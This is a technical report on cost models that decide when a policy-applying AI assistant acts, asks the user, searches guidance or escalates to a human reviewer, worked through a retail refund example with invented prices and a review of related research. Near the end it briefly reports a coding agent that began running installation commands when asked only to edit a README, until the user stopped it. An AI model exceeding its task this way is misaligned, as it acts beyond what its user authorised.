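# Cost models for choosing between asking users, retrieving guidance and escalating to humans

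## The choice and its costs

Companies use AI systems to apply written rules to individual cases, for example by checking a refund request against a refund policy or a hotel bill against an expense policy. Often the system cannot tell how a rule applies to a case. It can then act on its best guess, ask the user a question, retrieve written guidance, or escalate the case to a human reviewer. Asking, retrieving and escalating are *remedies*, ways to settle a doubt before acting. Each remedy has a cost, and so do the mistakes it prevents. A cost model puts both costs on one scale so that the system's designer can work out when to use a remedy and which one to choose.

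### One refund rule, three gaps

For example, a retailer's assistant might decide refunds under a one-line policy: "unused items within 30 days, except in hardship". When a customer wants to return a pair of boots, the assistant could get stuck in at least three ways, even with a policy this short.

Suppose the customer bought the boots twelve days ago and writes only that they don't fit. She is within the deadline, but the refund also depends on whether she has worn them outside. The order record doesn't show that, and she could answer in one word. This is a *missing fact*, meaning a fact about the case that the rule depends on and the system lacks. In this example, the user knows it.

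Suppose the boots are still in their box, but the customer bought them on 10 December and writes on 15 January, 36 days later. The assistant should refuse if it goes by the line of policy alone. But the retailer has sent its staff a memo that extends the deadline for holiday purchases to the end of January, and nobody added the memo to the assistant's instructions. This is *missing rule knowledge*, where the system has not seen written guidance that settles the case. Asking the customer won't help, since she has probably never heard of the memo either.

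A bereavement makes for a harder case. The boots are unworn, it is spring, and the customer writes on day 45 because her father died on day 20. Nobody disputes these facts, but the retailer has never defined "hardship" in writing. One sensible manager thinks it means money trouble and refuses the refund. Another thinks it covers any serious misfortune that kept the customer from meeting the deadline, and approves the refund. This is a case of *contested meaning*, in which competent readers have all the facts and texts but still disagree about what the rule requires. More searching will not turn up an answer, because nobody has decided the point yet.

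A real request can contain several of these gaps at once (the bereaved customer may also have worn the boots), but the arithmetic is easier to follow with one at a time.

### Who can settle what

The customer and the reviewer are both "humans in the loop", but they are useful for different things. The customer knows facts, such as whether she wore the boots, and her own wishes, such as whether she would take a larger size instead of the money. The reviewer has authority over the rule.

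Research on when AI agents should ask for help can often ignore this difference, because the same person fills both roles. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents that work for the same person. The first is working on a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone's midnight ends the business day. The second is building a checkout page and asks whether shoppers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both questions go to the person who assigned the work, and her answer settles them because she sets the specification.

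In a refund case, that person's role is divided between the customer and the reviewer. The bereaved customer cannot decide whether bereavement counts as hardship, and she has an obvious interest in the decision. The reviewer can decide, but does not know whether anyone wore the boots and would have to write to the customer to find out, which the assistant could have done at once. Retrieval interrupts neither of them, but it can only find what somebody has written down.

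Working systems already combine these remedies. The customer-service agents of OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, draw on knowledge resources and follow escalation rules, and Wang and colleagues note that the company can adjust the thresholds in those rules when staffing is tight. The software may therefore refer a question to a human on a quiet day but handle the same question itself on a busy one, which makes sense only if a reviewer's time is valuable and its value changes with demand.

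### Four kinds of cost

*User friction* is the time and effort a question takes, the irritation it causes the user, and the chance that she gives up. The customer bears most of it, but the retailer also loses if she drops the request and never shops there again.

Latency is the wait before a decision, which the customer also bears. A search adds little to this wait, but a reviewer's queue can add a lot. Reviewer load is the working time that escalated cases take up. The retailer pays the reviewers' wages, but other customers are affected too, because each case in the queue delays the ones behind it.

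*Error cost* is the loss from a wrong final decision, whoever bears it. If the assistant wrongly refuses, the customer is stuck with boots she can't use, whereas if it wrongly pays, the retailer loses the money. A retailer that counted only its own losses would see a wrong refusal as nearly free, at least until the customer complained or left.

Published models tend to cover some of these costs and leave out others. Wang and colleagues also use four types of cost, but theirs are different: a charge for every period in which a task stays unfinished, one for each search, one for interrupting the human with a question, and one for the time the human spends answering. They charge separately for interrupting and answering because an agent in their model can keep searching while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first, in which case the human is interrupted but spends no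 time answering. They don't include error cost. The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, so the work can only take too long or cost too much. That may be reasonable for a purchasing agent that needs a delivery time from an old order, but for a refund it would leave out most of what matters.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that weighs how ambiguous the request is, how bad a wrong action would be, and how much effort a question demands of the user. But the agent can only ask or act, and the model includes no human reviewer and nobody else waiting. The refund case needs a model that accounts for both the harm of mistakes, as Dong's does, and the limited availability of human help, as Wang's does.

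### The prices

All the figures below are invented, and they stay the same for the rest of the report. They are round so that readers can check the sums without a calculator.

| What happens | Price | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong final decision | $60 | The customer after a wrong refusal, the retailer after a wrong refund |
| A question to the customer | $1 | The customer |
| A retrieval | $0.10 | The retailer |
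| An escalation | $10 ($8 labour, $2 delay) | The retailer pays for the labour; waiting customers bear the delay |

Without help, the assistant decides correctly 60% of the time, whichever of the three gaps it faces. That is only 10 percentage points better than choosing at random between paying and refusing. A reviewer who examines a contested case is right 90% of the time.

"Right" needs a definition when competent readers disagree. In the bereavement case, it means here the decision the retailer would stand by if the people responsible for the policy thought the case through at length. A reviewer with a few minutes will usually, but not always, reach that decision.

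The single figure of $60 is also a simplification. It treats a wrong refusal and a wrong refund as equally bad, and it adds up losses that fall on different people as if one party bore them all. Both choices are debatable, and a retailer that used different weights could get different answers from the same calculation.

### Expected cost

The *expected cost* of an option is the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. If the assistant simply acts, there is a 60% chance that it is right and loses nothing, and a 40% chance that it is wrong and loses $60:

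0.6 × $0 + 0.4 × $60 = $24

The $24 is an average, since each refund costs either nothing or $60. Out of a hundred such refunds, the assistant gets about forty wrong, which costs $2,400 in total, or $24 per refund. A remedy is worth using if it reduces this average by more than its own price.

The calculation depends on both the chance of a mistake and the size of the loss. A rule based only on the system's confidence, such as "ask whenever confidence is below 80%", ignores the second. Dong and colleagues designed one of their tests to vary the size of the loss. The model plays a guessing game in which it either identifies an animal, for 1 point, or diagnoses a disease from a real conversation between a doctor and a patient, for 10 points. A 40% chance of a miss means an expected loss of 0.4 points in the first version and 4 points in the second, so questions that would be a nuisance when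 identifying an animal can be well worth asking when diagnosing a disease.

The idea of weighing the expected loss against the cost of finding out more comes from the statistics of business decisions. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, studied choices in which the state of the world is uncertain but the decision maker can first get more information at a cost. They use the *value of information*, meaning the expected improvement in the final decision from learning something before deciding, and subtract the cost of the information to get its *net value*. They suggest that value could be measured in units other than money, such as patients cured or hours of research. They also criticised statisticians who let conventional cut-offs such as .05 make their decisions, comparing this "superstitious awe" to the fear of the number 13. The same criticism could be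 made of a chatbot with a fixed confidence cut-off. Fienberg (2008), in *The Early Statistical Years*, an interview with Raiffa, credits the book with a tremendous impact on the revival of Bayesian statistics in the 1960s. Later authors usually cite either this book or a 1966 paper by Howard for the value of information. In pattern recognition, Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a program that may decline to classify a case, and how its errors fall as it declines more often. The cost of declining depends on who handles the case next. *Learning with Rejection*, a later paper in the same line, mentions the cost of routing a phone call to a customer representative, which is a form of escalation. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, added the option of asking the user. His LookOut program analysed emails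 as the user opened them, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then opened the calendar, asked first, or did nothing, whichever had the highest expected utility.

### Calibration

The assistant has to estimate the probability used in these calculations. *Calibration* is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the assistant reports 60% confidence on each of a hundred refunds and gets sixty right, it is calibrated on those refunds.

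Suppose instead that the assistant reports 90% confidence on the same hundred refunds and still gets only sixty right. Anyone who trusts the report will put the expected cost of acting at 0.1 × $60 = $6 per refund, which makes a $10 escalation look like a waste of money. The true expected cost is 0.4 × $60 = $24, so the estimate is $18 too low. The formula can't reveal this because the error is in the reported confidence. An underconfident assistant asks customers unnecessary questions and sends reviewers refunds that it would have got right.

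Research on classification with rejection met this problem early. Under Chow's rule, a program declines a case when the expected loss from deciding exceeds a fixed cost of declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this solves the problem if the true probability of each class is known. Those probabilities are rarely known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The retailer would then have one cut-off for granting refunds and another for refusing them, which could help if, for example, the assistant were far too confident in its refusals. Newer methods still depend on estimated probabilities. Dong and colleagues have the language model itself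 supply the probabilities for their formula, so the result can be no better than the model's estimate of its own uncertainty.

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score may also fail to identify the cases that need help. If an assistant reports 60% confidence on every refund, easy or hard, and is right on 60% of them overall, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish the hard cases from the easy ones.

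A confidence figure also doesn't identify the gap. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey of the field by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, distinguishes ambiguity and novelty as reasons for a program to decline a case. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes an ambiguous case as one in a region where the correct label is itself unclear. A novel case is in a region with little or no training data. The bereavement looks like ambiguity and the holiday memo looks a bit like novelty, but the fit is loose. Boots returned in January are not unusual, and an assistant that has never seen the memo may refuse them with high confidence because the 30-day rule is clear.

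The case of the boots that may or may not be worn fits even less well. Either decision could be correct given what the assistant can see, so a classifier would label the case ambiguous, as it would the bereavement case, perhaps with the same 60% confidence. Yet a $1 question to the customer would resolve the doubt about the boots, while nothing the assistant could ask the customer would resolve the doubt about hardship. *Misrouting* is sending a case to a remedy that cannot settle it, or to a more expensive one than it needs. An assistant that relies on confidence alone will misroute many cases.

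## When help is worth its price

An assistant that is 60% sure of a refund decision loses $24 on average by acting, so paying a reviewer $10 looks worthwhile. At 95% confidence, the expected loss is only $3, and the same review would waste money. Help stops being worth its price somewhere between these two confidence levels. To find that point, we assume for now that the assistant's confidence is calibrated and that the helper can resolve its uncertainty.

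### The break-even confidence

Take a reviewer who never makes a mistake. Escalating then costs $10 and nothing more, while acting costs the chance of a mistake times the error cost. Write p for the assistant's confidence in its best decision, c for the price of help and L for the error cost. Help is worth its price when

(1 − p) × L > c

which is the same as

p < 1 − c/L

In the refund case the threshold is 1 − 10/60 = 0.83, so the assistant should escalate if it is less than 83% confident and otherwise decide the case itself.

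This is Chow's rule, with the cost of declining written as a fraction of the error cost. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which that cost can vary by case. If a long queue doubled the price of an escalation to $20, the threshold would drop to 0.67 and the assistant would handle more cases itself. Cheaper help raises the threshold. For a $1 question that the customer always answers correctly, the threshold is 1 − 1/60 = 0.98, so the assistant should ask about the boots unless it is almost certain.

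The assistant only needs to know whether its confidence is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* illustrates this with a threshold of 0.8, where the decision is the same whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

### A helper who can be wrong

The reviewer in the running case is right about 90% of contested cases, not all of them. Escalating therefore costs $10 plus a 10% chance of losing $60, or $16. If q is the helper's chance of being right, help is worth its price when

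(1 − p) × L > c + (1 − q) × L

which simplifies to

p < q − c/L

The confidence above which the assistant should act without review falls from 0.83 to 0.9 − 10/60 = 0.73. If the assistant is 80% sure, acting has an expected cost of $12, which is more than the $10 for a perfect reviewer but less than the $16 for a real one.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the same threshold for what he calls Bayesian self-escalation. A small language model starts writing an answer, updates the probability that the answer will turn out right, and can hand the task to a larger, stronger model partway through. Early in the answer the threshold is higher than q − c/L, because handing over also saves the cost of the words the small model has yet to write. This extra term disappears by the end of the answer. The cost of help consists of computing and added delay, not wages. The algebra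 applies equally well to a human reviewer, but Shaikh's experiments provide little evidence about one.

The value of q should reflect how often the helper is right on the cases that reach her, which can be well below her accuracy on all cases. In Shaikh's experiment on 257 programming tasks, the small model solved 62.3% and the large one 80.9%. But the large model solved only 54 (56%) of the 97 tasks the small one had failed, since tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Shaikh's formula treats q as a constant, which he lists as a limitation. A retailer that measured its reviewers' accuracy on all refunds, including the easy ones, would probably set q too high and escalate too much. The experiment doesn't test the formula, because Shaikh tuned the threshold on the data instead of calculating it.

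Shaikh also shows that when the assistant uses the break-even threshold, its avoidable loss per case is at most the error cost times the average gap between its estimated and true chance of being right. If the refund assistant's confidence is off by 10 percentage points on average, miscalibration costs at most $6 per case. The real loss may be much smaller, because an error in confidence costs nothing unless it moves the case across the threshold. Overconfidence is the dangerous kind of miscalibration. In a simulation, Shaikh made 30% of the small model's failures look like successes. Final accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the model escalated less often even though it needed more help.

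The formula also works when a user may answer wrongly. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on assistants that remember their users' preferences, defines the total cost of asking as the cost of the question itself plus the chance of a wrong answer. If 95% of customers answered correctly about their boots, the threshold for asking would be 0.95 − 1/60 = 0.93. The 95% is made up, and the *CAPTURE* derivation is not evidence of how accurately real users answer.

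None of this applies to decisions that the assistant has no permission to make. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of systems that take the initiative, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) treat authorization as a constraint that an action must satisfy before the agent compares its value with anything else. If the retailer requires approval for refunds after day 30, the assistant can't pay the bereaved customer without that approval, even at 99% confidence.

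### When the two mistakes cost different amounts

So far a wrong refusal and a wrong refund have both cost $60. Suppose instead that a wrong refusal costs $90, because the customer keeps useless boots and may never come back, and a wrong refund costs $30, because the retailer can resell the boots. The average is still $60, but confidence in "the best decision" is no longer enough, because the cost of a mistake now depends on which decision that is. Let r be the probability that a refund is due. Refusing has an expected cost of r × $90, and refunding has one of (1 − r) × $30.

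With a perfect reviewer at $10, the assistant should refuse on its own only if r × 90 is below 10, which means r is under 11%. It can pay on its own if (1 − r) × 30 is below 10, which means r is over 67%. It therefore needs to be 89% sure before it refuses but only 67% sure before it pays. The table also covers the reviewer who is right 90% of the time, whichever decision is correct.

| Error costs and reviewer | Refuse alone if r is | Escalate if r is | Pay alone if r is |
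|---|---|---|---|
| $60 and $60, perfect reviewer | below 17% | 17% to 83% | above 83% |
| $90 and $30, perfect reviewer | below 11% | 11% to 67% | above 67% |
| $60 and $60, reviewer right 90% of the time | below 27% | 27% to 73% | above 73% |
| $90 and $30, reviewer right 90% of the time | below 15% | 15% to 47% | above 47% |

In the last row, the assistant should pay the refund without help even when it thinks the refund is slightly more likely not to be due. A wrong refund costs only $30 here, so when the odds are even, the assistant loses $15 on average if it pays and $16 if it escalates.

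A single confidence cut-off can't choose the right action in every case, because the same confidence can call for different actions. If the assistant is 60% sure that a refund is due, paying costs $12 and escalating costs $16.60, so it should pay. If it is 60% sure that a refund is *not* due, refusing costs $36, paying costs $18 and escalating costs $15.40, so it should escalate.

*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) already notes that the two thresholds for declining differ whenever the two error costs differ. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives explicit formulas that also allow the cost of declining to depend on the true class. A retailer may not know its error costs. For that case, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) limits the share of cases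 in each class that the program may decline, then looks for the most accurate classifier within those limits. A retailer could do something similar by fixing how many cases it can afford to review. It would still be trading one kind of mistake against the other, but it would not have to state the rate. The calculations from here on use $60 for both error costs again.

### The value of an answer

The threshold rule compares acting alone with asking a helper who returns a decision. A customer instead supplies a fact, and the assistant must then decide what to do with it. The value of information also covers this case, and calculating it takes four steps. They are shown here for the boots that may have been worn, when the assistant is 60% sure that they are unworn.

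1. *Find the cost of deciding now.* Paying has an expected cost of 0.4 × $60 = $24 and refusing 0.6 × $60 = $36. The better choice is to pay, at $24.
2. *Find the cost of deciding after each possible answer.* If the customer says the boots are unworn, the assistant pays. If she says they are worn, it refuses. Assuming that she tells the truth, the expected cost is $0 either way.
3. *Average over the answers and take the difference.* The average cost after the answer is 0.6 × $0 + 0.4 × $0 = $0. The value of information is $24 − $0 = $24.
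4. *Subtract the price.* The question costs $1, so its net value is $23.

In general,

value of information = expected cost of deciding now − average expected cost of deciding after the answer

net value = value of information − price

An answer has value only if it changes a decision. The assistant was already about to pay, so "unworn" changes nothing. "Worn" changes its decision and prevents a $60 mistake. That happens 40% of the time, which accounts for all of the $24.

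A truthful answer removes every doubt that matters in this case, so $24 is also the most that any source could be worth. Decision theorists call this limit the expected value of perfect information. At 60% confidence, we can therefore rule out a reviewer who costs $25 without estimating how good the reviewer is.

Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, use the same quantity, which they also call expected regret, to predict when people ask for clarification. In one of their experiments, about 120 people read short scenes and rated how likely they were to act or to ask. A mistake meant opening the wrong kitchen cabinet in the low-stakes version of a scene, and breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer in the high-stakes version. As the theory predicts, people were more inclined to ask when the stakes were higher, though being unsure had a larger effect. They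 were no more inclined to ask with three cabinets than with two. People's choices therefore seem to shift in the direction the theory predicts, but the size of the shift doesn't match the theory very closely.

The expected value of information, before subtracting its price, is never negative. Tuisov (2026) proves this in *Search as Computation Allocation* by noting that a decision maker can always ignore new information and decide as before, so the best decision with the information is at least as good on average. The proof assumes that the decision maker knows how reliable the source is. An assistant that believes a false answer can easily end up worse off. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) add that information is worth nothing to an assistant that acts the same way whatever it hears. For example, a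 chatbot wastes the customer's dollar if it asks whether the boots are worn and then applies the 30-day rule regardless of the answer.

### Less uncertainty, same decision

Many systems choose their questions by how much uncertainty an answer would remove. They usually measure uncertainty by *entropy*, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 when the outcome is certain. A question's *information gain* is the expected drop in entropy from its answer. Information gain can rank questions very differently from the value of information, though the two are easy to confuse.

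Suppose the assistant can ask the customer only one question. It can ask whether she has worn the boots, or it can ask whether the size or the colour is her reason for returning them, which it thinks equally likely. Asking for her reason has an information gain of 1 bit, and asking about wear, where the odds are 60 to 40, gains 0.97 bits. A system that maximised information gain would therefore ask for her reason. But the policy accepts unused boots whatever the reason, so both answers lead to the same decision and the question is worth $0, compared with $24 for the question about wear.

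A careful designer would measure only the uncertainty that bears on the decision, not all the uncertainty in the case. *CLAIM* (2026), a system for asking clarifying questions, comes close. It has several language models answer the user's request, groups their answers by meaning and computes the entropy across the groups. It repeats this after a simulated reply to each candidate question, and picks the question that lowers the entropy most. In the refund case the answers would be "pay" and "refuse". Learning that the customer dislikes the colour shouldn't change the mix of answers, so asking about the colour would score zero.

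Even then, the two measures can differ. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that it should pay, and can ask for a second opinion that is right 90% of the time and that it can overrule. If the opinion is "pay", the assistant's confidence rises to 99%. If it is "refuse", the confidence falls to 68%, but paying is still the better choice. The opinion has an information gain of about 0.12 bits, all of it about the right decision, but it is worth nothing because the assistant would pay either way.

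Tuisov shows that information gain equals decision value exactly when the final decision is a probability forecast scored with a logarithmic penalty for misplaced confidence. A weather service might work that way, but a refund desk has to pay or refuse. For other decisions, he shows that choosing by information gain can capture an arbitrarily small fraction of the best available value. If losses have an upper limit, a source that provides very little information about the right decision can't have much decision value either, so information gain can be used to rule out sources but not to pick the best of those that remain.

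Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built and compared two assistants that differ in how they decide whether to ask a question. REVOIR asks when the net value of asking is higher than that of answering at once, while REIGN uses information gain instead. Both had to answer ambiguous questions from a published dataset, with a language model playing the user. With GPT-5.4-mini, REIGN and a simpler entropy-based method gave answers about as good as REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. With a much smaller model, REVOIR reached its best score after 5.6 questions on average, while REIGN asked up to 9 and still scored slightly lower. REIGN kept asking because its uncertainty was still falling, although its answers had stopped improving, and at $1 a question the customer would pay for those extra questions. A real user, unlike the simulated one, might have left well before the ninth question.

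### Three sources

The formula extends directly to a choice between the customer, the written guidance and the reviewer. The assistant computes a net value for each source and uses one only if its net value is positive:

net value of a source = value of what that source could reveal about this case − its price

The value of help depends on both the source and what the assistant needs to know. In the bereavement case, neither the customer nor a search can settle what "hardship" means, so consulting either one leaves the assistant 60% sure and the expected loss at $24.

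| Option in the bereavement case | Chance of a right decision | Expected error cost | Price | Total | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 60% | $24 | $0 | $24 | – |
| Ask the customer | 60% | $24 | $1 | $25 | −$1 |
| Search the guidance | 60% | $24 | $0.10 | $24.10 | −$0.10 |
| Escalate to a reviewer | 90% | $6 | $10 | $16 | $8 |

Escalation is by far the most expensive source, but it is the only one worth using. Lowering the cost of the others wouldn't help. Even a free search would have a net value of zero, because it can't supply the missing information.

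Both formulas give a net value of $8 for the reviewer's help. She reduces the expected error cost from $24 to $6, saving $18, and subtracting the $10 price of her help leaves $8. Under the threshold rule, the net value of help is the distance to the threshold multiplied by the error cost. The assistant's 60% is about 13.3 percentage points below the threshold of about 73%, and 13.3% of $60 is $8.

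But the threshold only works once the assistant has identified which source can settle the case. In the bereavement case, if the assistant sets q = 1 for the customer because customers are usually honest, the formula gives a threshold of 0.98 and the assistant asks her a pointless question. The right value of q is 0.6, the assistant's own accuracy, because it still has to guess after her reply.

### A test with language models

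Dong and colleagues turned the formula into a procedure that a language model can carry out during a conversation. It uses points instead of dollars and works like this:

1. The model assigns a probability to each possible truth, for example to each of 15 diseases.
2. It calculates the value of the best action under those probabilities. With 10 points for a correct diagnosis, a 40% favourite is worth 4 points.
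3. It considers a few questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as yes and no, and predicts how likely each answer is.
4. For each possible answer, it estimates the probabilities again and recalculates the value of the best action.
5. It averages these values for each question, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of asking.
6. It asks the question with the highest net value and repeats the process with the real answer. If no question has a positive net value, or if it has used up its allowance of questions, it acts.

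They tried this in four domains. Two are the guessing games described earlier, animals for 1 point and diseases for 10, which they combine as Mixed 20 Questions. In the third, the model sees a user's five past flight choices and predicts which of three new flights the user will prefer. The fourth is an online shop where the researchers removed details from the customer's request, so that "a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "a t-shirt".

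They compared the procedure with four simpler policies: never asking, always asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence reaches a threshold. For the fixed number and the threshold, they tried several settings and kept the best, which gives those two policies an advantage they wouldn't have in a new task. The models were GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

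The paper reports that the procedure matched or beat the best of these policies in 18 of 20 conditions. In its most prominent result, on Mixed 20 Questions with GPT-4 and a penalty of 0.01 points per question, the procedure scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. (Scores can exceed 11 because the published totals add up ten animal games for every diagnosis.) One worked example suggests why the procedure does better. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions at 55% confidence and correctly guessed "alpaca", while the threshold policy made the same guess at question 17. In the diagnosis, the threshold policy stopped at 90% confidence with the wrong disease, while the procedure asked four more questions and got it right.

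The comparison with 11.49 overstates the procedure's advantage, though. Always asking 20 questions scored 14.40 in the same setting, slightly more than the procedure. Choosing questions carefully gains little there because each one deducts only 0.01 points. At 0.05 points per question, the procedure scored 9.10, while the best fixed number of questions, ten, scored 8.30. With GPT-4 in the online shop at the same deduction, never asking scored 0.54 and the procedure scored 0.52. The count of 18 therefore seems to include some narrow losses as matches.

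The results at higher costs are more worrying. With Gemini, the procedure's biggest lead was 1.36 points, at a cost of 0.05. At 0.10 it was 0.90 points behind the best threshold, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, when it could have scored about 0 by asking nothing. The procedure asks only when the expected gain exceeds the question's cost, so if the model's probabilities had been right, this shouldn't have happened except by bad luck. The model most likely overestimated what its questions would achieve. Dong and colleagues found that the models were reasonably calibrated about animals and less so about diseases, the game with ten times as much at stake.

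That weakness comes from having the model estimate its own beliefs. The procedure also evaluates only one question at a time. Suppose the retailer also accepted late returns from customers who had kept both the box and the tags, and the assistant thought each had a 40% chance, independently of the other. The chance of both is 16%, so it would refuse. If the customer said they had the box, the chance would rise to 40% and it would still refuse, so the first question seems worthless and the assistant never asks it. Yet asking about the box, and then about the tags if the customer has the box, would prevent a $60 mistake 16% of the time. That is worth $9.60, and the questions would cost $1.40 on average.

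Looking only one step ahead can also make an assistant seek help too soon. In Shaikh's simulation, the threshold rule did not account for the chance that the small model would soon have more information, and it escalated 62% of tasks after the first token. A rule that planned further ahead cost less and was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 93.4% for the threshold rule.

The questions in Dong's experiments are closed, because the model has to list every possible answer to average over them. This works for "Have you worn the boots outside?" but not for "What happened?", which might be the better question for a customer who writes two weeks late and gives no reason.

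The researchers also chose the cost of a question. They assigned every question the same cost, so the tenth counted no more than the first, and they leave measuring the actual cost to future studies of real users.

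## What a question costs the user

In the refund case, a question is assumed to cost the customer $1, which includes reading and answering it, the interruption, the wait for a decision, and the chance that she gives up. If she values her time at $24 an hour, or 40 cents a minute, taking half a minute to read "Have you worn the boots outside?" and reply costs her 20 cents. If she had already gone back to work, spending another minute finding the chat and then her place again costs 40 cents. If she drops her request, she keeps boots she can't use. There is a 60% chance that the $60 refund was due, so her expected loss is 0.6 × $60 = $36. A 1% chance that she gives up therefore adds 36 cents, which leaves 4 cents for the wait.

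A customer in a chat can reply at once, so asking a question causes little delay. An agent that halts a long job until its user is back from lunch loses much more time, unless it has other work to do.

The total depends heavily on how many customers give up. If 5% did so instead of 1%, abandonment alone would cost $1.80 per question, and the total would be $2.44. The retailer can reduce this loss by having the assistant pay on its best guess when a customer stops replying. The expected loss is then $24, compared with $36 if the assistant closes the request, which has the same effect as refusing it.

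### What researchers have measured

Abandonment is the easiest effect to count. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), 11 of 30 interviews by the agent ended early. Patients stopped two because they took too long, more than an hour each, and research staff stopped two more because the patients had to leave for an appointment. An hour-long interview is much more demanding than a single short question, but some of the complaints would also apply to shorter conversations. Participants mentioned repetitive questions, a term they didn't understand, and messages that contained two or three questions.

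People will answer quite a few questions if each one is easy. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) found that users answered 11.4 questions per product on average, with a median of 7. About half said afterwards that they were willing to answer 6 to 10. The average is well above the median, so a minority of very patient users must have given many of the answers. Study participants have also agreed to spend the time, so a customer requesting a refund would probably stop sooner.

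*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) tests patience more directly. Participants try to make an image generator reproduce a picture. The assistant asks them up to 15 questions, and they can stop answering whenever they like. The researchers paid a bonus for good results because they expected some people to click straight through to the end.

There is much less evidence about interruption. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on long tasks with missing instructions, lists interruption, delay and lost trust as drawbacks of asking a question, but measures none of them. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), a paper on limiting how often an agent may interrupt, annotators compared pairs of conversations by how burdensome they were. The users were simulated, so no real person had experienced the interruptions the annotators judged.

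Buttons with ready-made answers make replying quicker, but they can also hinder users. In *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024), a study of clarifying questions in web search, users were less satisfied with two options than with more, and no single number was best. Two buttons are enough for asking whether boots have been worn, but not for asking why the user is returning them.

### Why the third question costs more than the first

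Each question uses up more of the user's patience, so she probably becomes more likely to leave as the conversation goes on. If she leaves late, she also wastes the effort she has already put in. And if her answers so far support the refund, she now has more to lose by leaving.

Suppose that after two answers the assistant is 95% sure that a refund is due, and that a third question would drive away 6% of customers (a made-up figure). Losing a customer at this point costs 0.95 × $60 = $57 on average, so the risk adds 0.06 × $57 = $3.42 to the cost of the question. Adding 64 cents for the customer's time and the wait brings the total to $4.06. A perfect answer would be worth only 0.05 × $60 = $3, so the assistant should pay the refund without asking. If the question were assumed to cost a flat $1 instead, the assistant would ask it.

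Putting several questions in one message interrupts the user less often, but the message takes longer to read and the user may answer only part of it. Pu and colleagues used a language model to look for faults in agents' questions. The most common was poor wording, mainly because the agent had packed several questions into one.

### Questions the customer can't answer

The bereaved customer can't settle whether bereavement counts as hardship. If the assistant asks her anyway, she will probably say yes, and she may well believe it.

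Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that a refund is not due. Refusing has an expected cost of $24. If the assistant asks the customer, hears "yes" and treats the matter as settled, it pays a refund that has a 60% chance of being wrong. The expected cost is then $36, plus $1 for the question, which is $13 more than refusing without asking. An assistant that gave her opinion no weight would have lost only the dollar. The mistake is to treat a guess from someone with a stake in the answer as a fact about the policy. The assistant can make the same mistake with the holiday memo if it asks a customer whether the shop extends its deadline after Christmas.

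Asking a customer can still be useful when the customer has something to gain from lying. Suppose that half of the customers who wore their boots outside deny it. Then 20% of all customers admit it and the assistant correctly refuses to pay them, while another 20% lie and it wrongly pays them. The expected error cost falls from $24 to $12, so a $1 question saves a net $11. If every customer with worn boots lied, all the answers would be the same and the question would be worth nothing.

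A user who answers "I don't know" is much safer than one who guesses confidently, because the assistant can tell that its question has failed. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their REVOIR assistant with a simulated user who brushed off a fifth of its questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still gave better answers than the other methods when it had only one attempt. With a small model and a user who could correct it afterwards, it came within 0.004 points of REIGN, the version that maximises information gain, while asking roughly half as many questions. But the simulated user never gave a confident wrong answer, the kind that does the damage in the bereavement case.

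### Acting first and correcting later

An assistant can also act on its best guess and let the user put it right. This saves the question whenever the guess is correct. Write p for the assistant's confidence, L for the error cost, d for the chance that the user notices a mistake while it is still reversible, and k for the cost of fixing it:

expected cost of acting first = (1 − p) × [d × k + (1 − d) × L]

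Suppose a correction costs $2, for the time it takes to complain and get a second decision. At 60% confidence, if users catch every mistake, acting first costs 0.4 × $2 = $0.80, slightly less than a $1 question with a reliable answer. But if users catch fewer than about 99% of mistakes, the question is cheaper, because each uncaught mistake costs $60. At 95% confidence, mistakes are much rarer, and acting first is cheaper as long as users catch at least 69% of them.

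It doesn't work well for the boots. The assistant's best guess is to pay, and a customer who gets money she wasn't due is unlikely to write back and say so. The assistant could refuse instead and invite her to object. This would wrongly refuse 60% of customers, and at $2 per objection it would cost $1.20 on average even if all of those customers objected. If one in ten of them didn't, the average would rise to $4.68.

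Correction works better when the user can see the result and undo it. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of conversations between real users and coding agents, for example, one user pointed out a data field the agent had overlooked, and another had the agent's work reverted and asked for a different approach. A third, who had asked for a README edit, stopped the agent when it started running installation commands.

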